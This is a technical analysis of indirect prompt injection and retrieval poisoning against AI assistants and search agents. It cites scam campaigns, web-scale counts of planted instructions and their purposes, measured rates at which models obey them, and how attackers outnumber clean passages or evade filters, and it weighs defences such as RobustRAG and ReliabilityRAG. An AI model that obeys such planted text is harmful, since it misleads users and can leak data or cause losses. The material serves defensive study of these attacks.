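Criminals have also tried to get their pages retrieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used a fake software documentation site to run a payment scam, and the other used a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both cases, the attackers pushed their site up the search results, where AI agents were more likely to find it, to try to meet the retrieval condition, and hid instructions on its pages to try to meet the influence condition.

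An automated reviewer reads whatever a scammer submits, so a scam aimed at one doesn't need retrieval. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained hidden instructions telling an AI system to approve the ad. The team called it the first real example of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad checker.

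### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. The rest were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

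The instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. These pages were on 285 hosts, so one site owner's decision could add hundreds of pages to the count. The researchers identified who had added each instruction.

| Who added the text | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties, in listings such as job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
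| Users, in comments and other posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Most of the text therefore came from people writing on their own websites. Those people are also outsiders to a company whose pipeline reads the open web, so user-generated content is only part of the company's exposure. If third-party listings are included, people other than the site's operator wrote 19.4% of the instructions, so 1.8% understates how much of the text outsiders added to somebody else's site.

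The scan probably missed much of what users plant. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a snapshot is unlikely to catch a comment that moderators delete within hours. The search also looked for explicit commands, mostly in English, so it would miss poisoned text that contains no instructions, such as the recommendations in the WARP experiments.

Among the pages found to contain planted instructions, 66% of those with an archived copy from about a year earlier already had them then. Instructions in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs, seem to disappear faster. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded pages with such instructions in January 2026, 34% of the instructions were gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed.

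### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their total to 15,387 instructions. They sorted these by purpose, and some fell into more than one category.

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce useless output | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
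| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replacing the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a person, product or website | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

More than half of the instructions are meant to disrupt AI systems, but many site owners use them to keep crawlers away and may see that as self-defence. Only 13 are requests for the kind of information EchoLeak could have exposed.

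Google also scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and then had people check the results. It found pranks, promotional text, attempts to deter crawlers and a small number of attempts to steal data. In April 2026, it reported that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of cases or hundreds.

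Unit 42 also gave no total for the attempts in its own security data, only percentages. It classed 28.6% as requests for irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 9.5% as attempts to get past content moderation. By contrast, Khodayari and colleagues put only 157 instructions, about 1%, in their category for harmful commands, such as deleting a database.

The two groups looked at different sets of pages, which may explain much of that gap. They also measured different things. Unit 42 rates an attempt by the damage it would do if it worked, not by how likely it is to work, so a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical. Google found websites with similar commands to delete a user's files, but considered one simple example unlikely to succeed. It attributed most of the malicious text it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing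 pranks.

Estimates of how much of the planted text people can see also differ. Unit 42 found that 37.8% was in plain sight, while Khodayari and colleagues reported 5.1% for instructions in ordinary page elements, or 8% excluding pages that no longer loaded and text that had disappeared. Even 8% may be too low, because they counted text as hidden if it lay outside the visible part of the browser window or had a contrast ratio below 4.5. Readers can often see such text by scrolling down or looking more closely, so a person reviewing pages for planted instructions might catch more than these lower figures suggest.

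The companies that publish these reports sell security products or compete to sell AI systems, so they have reasons to present the threat as urgent but manageable. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint, another security company that studied such attacks, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. However, people can also copy a well-known phrase without working together. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions but said that their data didn't show coordination.

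### From planted text to real harm

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They selected 100 different instructions and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them, giving the models each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was in plain text, 1.1% when it was in HTML and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text.

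Many retrieval pipelines convert pages to plain text, so 3.9% is the most relevant figure. It may be too low for instructions that survive the conversion, because some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models in that format. About half of all the instructions in the study were in HTTP headers, which are extra information that a server sends with a page, and a plain-text version leaves them out.

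The rate for complete responses is low partly because of failures unrelated to security. These responses were often too long for the models, and 25.8% of runs ended in an error. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

If an agent read 10 million pages chosen at random from the archive, about 81 would contain planted instructions. At a success rate of 3.9%, the agent would follow the instructions on about three of those pages, and the most likely result would be useless output.

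Real agents mostly read pages that a search engine ranks highly, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the most popular websites. This would lead to fewer successful attacks than if agents chose pages at random. Attackers who manipulate search rankings, as in the Zscaler campaigns, would increase the number.

None of the scans can measure exposure directly, because they examine web pages and not the prompts that models receive. They count instructions on pages that no AI system ever reads and miss instructions in private emails that a company's assistant retrieves every day. They can also miss planted text if a website shows it only to AI agents and gives ordinary crawlers a harmless page.

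A laboratory success rate also does not measure how often an attack causes harm. In the WARP experiments, an attack counted as successful if a report mentioned an invented product, whether or not a reader would have bought it. An instruction to transfer money is harmless if the assistant cannot make payments, but if it can, obeying once is enough to cause a loss. Some harm could also go unnoticed, because a person who buys a supplement on a chatbot's recommendation may never learn that the recommendation began with a comment the seller posted on Reddit.

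## Which defences keep up as the corpus grows

The software company can defend its help assistant in three places, and the cost of each defence depends on different things. The cost of scanning every incoming document rises with the size of the corpus and the number of edits. Deciding which sources to trust costs more as the number of sources grows. Checking only the passages that a search returns costs more as *k* and the number of questions grow, so a corpus a hundred times larger costs no more to defend this way. However, some of the cheapest defences fail when several planted texts reach the model together.

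### Scanning ten million documents

Suppose the corpus holds 10 million documents, and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 |
| Good | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one in 1,050 of the detector's flags is correct. Reviewing each flagged document for one minute would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 good documents.

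After the first scan, the company has to check only new and edited documents. If 1% of the corpus changes each day, these checks still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Whenever the company improves the detector, it also has to rescan the whole corpus to find what the old version missed.

The 95% detection rate probably overstates the protection, because an attacker whose post disappears can write another. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who writes 14 versions has a 51% chance of getting at least one through. Versions of the same text are unlikely to be independent, but an attacker who learns what the detector looks for can do better than these odds.

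### Moving the check to retrieval

The company could instead run the same detector on the ten passages the search returns for each question. For each question, the chance that it removes at least one good passage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. About 38 of 400 refund questions a day would lose at least one good passage.

Deleting every flagged document at ingestion would lose as many of the ten best passages per question, on average, as checking at retrieval, since each passage would have the same 1% chance of being removed. But a check at retrieval covers only documents retrieved for some question, and it can take the question into account.

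Flags raised at retrieval are also more likely to be correct if planted text is overrepresented in the results. Suppose 1% of questions bring up one planted passage. Then one retrieved passage in 1,000 is malicious, compared with one document in 100,000 in the corpus, and 8.7% of flags are correct instead of 0.1%. Most flags are still wrong, and nobody can review them while the customer waits, so the pipeline has to drop flagged passages automatically.

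The harm from wrongly removing a passage depends on how many others answer the same question. Losing one of six passages that give the refund period makes no difference. If only one passage explains a newly launched feature, removing it removes the answer, probably for good, because the detector is likely to flag the same passage every time. Sung and colleagues' word-overlap filter did similar harm, halving ranking quality on one clean collection.

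The number of retrieval checks also grows with traffic. One million questions that each retrieve ten passages require 10 million checks, as many as the full scan. Storing each passage's result until someone edits the passage avoids most repeat checks, unless the result depends on the question.

### Changing how documents match a question

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, proposed two defences that try to keep planted text out of the results. Both target documents that an attacker has altered so that the search returns them for questions they would not normally match.

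RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, five in the main tests, and gives each fragment its own vector. It then averages the vectors in groups. With groups of three, five fragments make ten combinations, so each document gets ten vectors. The pipeline runs ten searches and keeps the documents that appear most often. Text added to one fragment has less effect once its vector is averaged with those of clean fragments. The number of vectors grows with the corpus, reaching 100 million for 10 million documents.

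RAGMask works on the search results. It retrieves more documents than the model needs, hides a few words at a time in each one, and measures how much the document's similarity to the question falls. If a short stretch of text accounts for too much of the match, RAGMask deletes that stretch and ranks the documents again. With 20 candidates of 500 tokens each and ten tokens hidden at a time, it runs the embedding model 1,000 times per question, whatever the size of the corpus.

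The results below are for Natural Questions, with RAGPart averaging three fragments at a time. "Clean" is the share of questions for which the search returned at least one relevant document when there was no attack. "Attack" is the share for which it returned at least one planted document under an attack that rewrites the whole document in fluent prose.

| Search model | Clean, no defence | Clean, RAGPart | Clean, RAGMask | Attack, no defence | Attack, RAGPart | Attack, RAGMask |
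|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences stopped most attacks, including simpler ones that repeat the question. They also made retrieval on clean data worse, despite the abstract's claim that they preserve utility. Across this dataset and the financial collection FiQA, it fell by 16 to 37 percentage points with RAGPart and by 9 to 20 with RAGMask.

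RAGMask's figures for clean retrieval and attacks also come from different settings, with one token hidden at a time for clean retrieval and ten for the attacks. A separate test on FiQA hid ten tokens at a time for both. With a strict limit on how much any stretch of text could contribute, clean retrieval fell from 74% to 66% and attack success fell from 95% to 7%. With a looser limit, clean retrieval returned to 74%, but the attack succeeded 49% of the time.

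Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false statement that naturally matches the question. The comment about 90-day refunds is such a statement. All of it is about refunds, so any fragment resembles the question, and nothing at this stage shows that the comment is false.

### Reading passages separately

RobustRAG assumes that some planted text will get through and limits what it can do. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a procedure with four steps:

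1. The pipeline divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more.
2. The model answers the question from each group without seeing the others, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The pipeline extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those with low counts.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

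A planted comment therefore adds one to the count whether it mentions 90 days once or a hundred times. A planted instruction can affect only the answer from its own group.

Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so another version combines the groups word by word. It adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word after reading each group, then picks the word with the highest total. If that word's lead over the runner-up is too small, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any documents.

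On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary pipeline. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages. Most of their tests allowed for one malicious passage in ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of the attacks they ran from over 90% to about 10%. The 38% is lower than those results might suggest because the proof has to cover every possible attack.

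### How many planted passages break a vote

A majority vote shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the help assistant retrieves ten passages about refunds and the model reads each one separately. Seven give the correct period of 30 days, one outdated article gives 14 days, and two don't answer the question.

Now *b* planted passages enter the top ten and push out *b* clean ones. In the worst case, all the displaced passages gave the correct answer, and the planted ones support the strongest wrong answer already there. If *R* clean passages were right and *W* supported that wrong answer, the correct answer still wins when

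*R* − *b* > *W* + *b*, or *b* < (*R* − *W*) / 2

With *R* = 7 and *W* = 1, two planted passages leave the correct answer ahead by 5 votes to 3. Three produce a 4–4 tie, and the guarantee fails.

| Correct votes | Votes for one wrong answer | No answer | Planted passages needed to tie or win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Corpus growth can change all three quantities in the formula by adding correct, outdated or planted documents about refunds, even though corpus size isn't one of them.

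The vote also works only if each correct passage contains the whole answer, the model reads it correctly, and the pipeline counts "30 days" and "a month" as the same vote. Questions that need facts from two documents don't meet the first condition if each group holds one passage. Larger groups help, but ten passages in groups of two give only five votes.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that search rarely returns enough passages that each answer the question alone, and that reading them separately takes too much computation. Ten groups require eleven calls to the model instead of one. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) give the first objection some support in *ReliabilityRAG*. On average, 26% of the documents they retrieved through Google for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Other documents may have given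 the answer in different words. But if only two or three passages in ten support the correct answer, one or two planted texts can be enough to overturn the vote.

### Looking for contradictions

ReliabilityRAG also starts by having the model answer from each passage separately, and discards passages that produce no answer. A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers, and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The pipeline finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives it to the first model, which writes the final answer from the passages themselves. If two sets are equally large, the pipeline chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

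Suppose six passages give a refund period of 30 days, three planted ones give 90 days, and one explains how to request a refund without giving a period. The last passage is consistent with both groups, so the largest consistent set has seven passages: that one and the six that give 30 days. It excludes all three planted passages.

Shen and colleagues tested this defence with one planted instruction in ten passages. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini. Natural Questions results are the percentage of correct answers, and biography results are the average score out of 100 that a language model gave to short biographies.

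| Task | Defence | No attack | Planted text ranked first | Planted text ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

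ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack. Its advantage was largest for biographies, where a list of keywords leaves out most of what a reader wants.

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and honest passages never disagree, the defence selects exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half are malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof only covers cases where at most 20% of passages are malicious. In simulations where the checker wrongly found contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, the defence held up until about 30% to 35% of passages were malicious.

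The proof's condition becomes harder to meet as the pipeline reads more passages, because the rate of false contradictions must be below 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of honest passages. That limit is 6.25% for eight honest passages and 1.25% for forty. The checker was 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one, which doesn't establish that it meets either limit. In practice, the defence seems to tolerate more errors than the proof allows. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the checker's verdicts, ReliabilityRAG still answered 62% to 64% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with one planted passage among ten.

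Honest passages often disagree, for example about which antivirus program is best. A planted recommendation also doesn't have to contradict anything, since a report can add one more product to a list of good ones. A defence that looks for contradictions might therefore miss much of the manipulation tested in the WARP experiments.

Trusting highly ranked passages also makes a defence weaker when planted text ranks highly. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples a few passages, favouring those near the top. In a test with 50 passages, planted text was selected for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last and 61.4% when it ranked first. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top of a web search is hard, but Xiang and colleagues don't treat ranking as reliable, because attackers can manipulate it. Xiang and colleagues' caution seems right for a small corpus, where a text that repeats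 the question often ranks near the top, and for attackers who comment on a web page that already ranks well.

### A test with five planted texts for five places

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested planted texts that support the same false answer but differ in style and argument. Many filters look for near-copies, so this variety should help planted texts get past them.

Chen and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the attack added five texts to the full Wikipedia collection used with that question set, which has 5.2 million passages for HotpotQA and 2.7 million for Natural Questions. The pipeline passed five passages to the model. An attack counted as a success only if the answer contained the false claim and left out the correct one. The rates below are averages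 over the three models, for an attacker with no access to the search model.

| Defence | What it relies on | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | Reasoning about which passages are useful | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters of similar passages, then the model's judgement | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
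| SeCon-RAG | Clusters and meaning, then consistency | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGuard | Fluency and unusually close matches | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | Separate reading | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Astute RAG | The model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Contradictions | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |

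TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG stopped nearly all of PoisonedRAG's similar texts but far fewer of the new attack's varied texts. When the attacker had access to the search model, the new attack's success rate on HotpotQA rose to 36% against TrustRAG and 38% against SeCon-RAG.

Even so, those two defences did better than the rest. In further tests with the Qwen model, the clustering filter let through 90.5% of the planted passages that the search returned, yet the attack succeeded only 43.6% of the time, compared with 93.0% without a defence. The steps after the filter must therefore have caused most of the reduction. If those steps relied on information from the model's training, they would help less with questions about a company's refund policy, which the model could answer only from the documents.

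ReliabilityRAG gave no protection, but this doesn't refute its guarantee. In a separate run with the same search model, about 86% of the planted texts reached the top five, an average of more than four per question. The planted passages were therefore the majority, and a method that picks the largest consistent group will pick them. PoisonedRAG worked just as well against ReliabilityRAG, so the variety made no difference.

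RobustRAG was tested against the same majority. The tested version kept a keyword if it appeared in two of five answers, so two planted texts could get a false keyword into the final prompt. Its lower attack success rates may partly reflect the scoring, which counted an attack as failed if the answer mentioned both the false and the correct keyword.

A fairer test of the guarantees would use fewer planted texts than clean ones. Chen and colleagues tried two planted texts for five places. The attack succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for five planted texts, averaged over all nine set-ups, both datasets and both levels of access to the search model. They don't break that result down by defence, so it doesn't show how well separate reading works when planted texts are in the minority.

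The experiment shows that an attacker can exceed the bound by planting only a few passages, even in a corpus of millions. Retrieving 20 passages instead of five would force the attacker to plant more, but reading each passage separately would then take more computation, and the additional passages would match the question less well.

### Controlling which sources fill the places

Having the model read each passage separately works as a defence only if the number of planted passages that reach it is limited, and the search itself doesn't limit them. The operator can set a limit by using provenance, a record of where each text came from.

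| Control | What it lowers | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of approved sources | Writable points | First-hand accounts, and answers to problems that staff haven't covered | Tested in He's thesis, where the graph remained a way in |
| Separate indexes by trust level | Reachable points, where trusted documents cover the question | Good public answers that a trusted document displaces | Calculation only |
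| Delayed indexing of new posts and edits | Malicious posts in the index at one time | The newest answers | Indirect, from measured removal times |
| Limit on passages per source | Planted passages per question | Further useful pages from the same site | Indirect, from attacks that used one source or several |
| Rebuilding derived copies after removal | The time planted text stays active | Computing time, and cached answers that were correct | Worked in Eric's small test |

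Approving sources takes much less work than approving documents, because new pages from a trusted publisher need no separate approval. But a single allowlist entry can cover many writers. Approving Reddit admits text from all of its 121 million daily users and anyone who joins later. Blocking such platforms barely lowered the automatic grades of one agent's reports, though those grades may not reflect what readers lose.

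Delaying indexing keeps out posts that moderators remove quickly. A two-day delay would have kept out most of newcomers' reverted Wikipedia edits, but more than a fifth lasted longer than 48 hours. The posts that get through are the ones that last longest. If a forum receives 100 malicious posts a day, and 90% last two hours while 10% last 30 days, about 308 are live at any moment. With a week's delay, only ten a day enter the index, but each stays there for 23 days, so the index holds about 230 at once. The delay keeps out 90% of the malicious posts but lowers the number present at any moment by only a quarter. It also keeps honest answers about a newly launched feature out of the index for a week after they are posted.

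Limiting each source to one passage stops a single account from filling the top ten. An attacker with ten accounts can get around this, so the limit has to apply to something harder to obtain in quantity, such as an established website or a verified customer. The limit also blocks only the weaker tactic of planting many pages from one source. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* found that planted pages were more persuasive when they came from several sources. The company's own help centre would need an exemption, because it may have several good articles on the same question.

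Keeping trusted and public text in separate indexes puts a firmer bound on an attacker's influence. Suppose the assistant retrieves eight passages from staff-written articles and two from public comments, then gives the answer that the most passages support. Planted comments can supply at most two passages and can't displace a staff passage. The correct answer wins if three staff passages support it, or four if one outdated staff passage supports the same wrong answer as the comments. This holds however many comments an attacker posts, provided that outsiders can't write to the trusted index and that summaries of comments don't end up in it.

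Shen and colleagues' method can use such trust scores, but in their experiments the weights came only from search rank, so its performance with source-based scores is untested. The arrangement also fails when staff haven't written anything on the subject. If a customer asks about a feature launched that morning, the eight trusted passages give no answer and two planted comments win the vote. The assistant can avoid this by refusing to answer until a trusted article exists.
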